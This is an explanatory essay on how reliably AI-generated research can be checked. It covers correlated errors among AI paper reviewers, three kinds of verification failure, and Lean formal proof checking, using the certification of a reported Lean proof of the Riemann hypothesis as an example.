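Research papers have no test suite, so a developer who wants to filter them has to rely on AI reviewers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared up to eight AI reviewers from different model families with the original human reviews and decisions on 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences.

Each AI reviewer agreed with a human reviewer's scores about as well as another human did. But all eight AI reviewers together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, such as using more varied models and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

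In another experiment, nine AI adjudicators read a paper's reviews and recommended whether to accept it. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes one paper that the conference had rejected. All nine adjudicators recommended accepting it when they read the AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it when they read the original human reviews. Across the experiment, all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones.

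A unanimous vote is weak evidence if every adjudicator has read reviews with the same omissions. It is harder to establish whether the adjudicators were wrong, because conference decisions are an unreliable standard of correctness. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The comparison also favours the human reviews, because the conferences based their decisions on them. An adjudicator who reads those reviews should agree with the original decision more often than one who reads AI reviews, even if the AI reviews are just as good.

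The count of missed weaknesses has a similar bias, since it leaves out problems that only the AI reviewers noticed. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite mixed results from medicine. Two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. But human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. It is quite possible that one AI review is better than one human review but that seven more AI reviews add little to it.

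### Three kinds of failure

The failures in these studies are of three kinds, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check is incomplete | A flawed proof that the verifier passed; a patch that breaks code the tests don't cover; a weakness that no AI reviewer noticed | More tests, a search for specific errors, or a formal proof checker |
| The task is misread | A valid proof about the wrong kind of convolution | Someone who knows what was meant compares the answer with the question |
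| The score never measured the quality | Working code that ignores the project's conventions; a correct proof that somebody published decades ago | A separate check or gold label for that quality |

When a patch does not solve the reported problem, it may contain a bug, or the model may have misunderstood the report. METR's categories do not distinguish between these causes.

Of Aletheia's 200 graded responses, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. Of those, 13 answered the intended question, and four of the 13, or 2% of all the graded responses, seemed to be new. A perfect check of the mathematics would have removed all 137 flawed proofs, but those four would have been only about 6% of the responses left.

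Selection can favour answers that misread the task, because the wrong version of a problem is often easier. Suppose that 1% of a generator's answers solve the intended problem and 5% solve a trivial version of it. A perfect check of the reasoning accepts both kinds, so rejection sampling returns an answer to the intended problem only one time in six, and drawing more candidates does not improve that rate.

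Selecting outputs by score changes a quality the score doesn't measure only if the two are related. Stroebl and colleagues found that correct programs also tended to be more readable, so in that case better tests would probably make the selected programs more readable too. If the quality conflicts with the score, selection makes it worse. For example, optimizing summaries for factual consistency led models to leave out numbers.

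### Formal proofs

Formal proof checking nearly eliminates incomplete checks. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Its 17 million lines of Lean are far more than anyone could read.

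The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
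2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
4. The proof is valid. Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof, which contains no running code that could interfere with them. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

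A Lean file can add axioms, so a careless or dishonest author could assume the result instead of proving it. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Checks like these have a false positive rate of practically zero, so even if a generator succeeds only once in a million attempts, the proofs that pass are correct. The checks are worse at accepting correct work, because a correct proof in prose doesn't count until someone translates it into Lean. Feng and colleagues preferred a prose verifier partly because so little of the research literature exists in Lean, which limits the results that a formal proof can build on.

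This guarantee applies to the formal statement, which can differ from the intended question in small ways. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer is negative, so the statement that n − 1 is less than n is false when n is 0. A system asked to settle a conjecture that contains such an expression could disprove it with a correct but worthless counterexample.

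Experts had settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but less famous problems seldom have a vetted formal statement, and their original wording may be unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a proof that the AI system Aristotle wrote in Lean. When work on the problem began, the version on Bloom's site was vague and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Lean can check a proof of any one reading, but people have to decide which reading is right.

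Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, which the site had copied faithfully from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, so this was not the version he intended. A Lean proof of the same statement would have passed every check, because an accurate translation preserves a mistake in the original.

Lean also does not measure whether a proof helps people understand why a theorem is true. Two days after Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, KIberblick reported that nobody yet understood it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities were looking forward to work explaining its new ideas.
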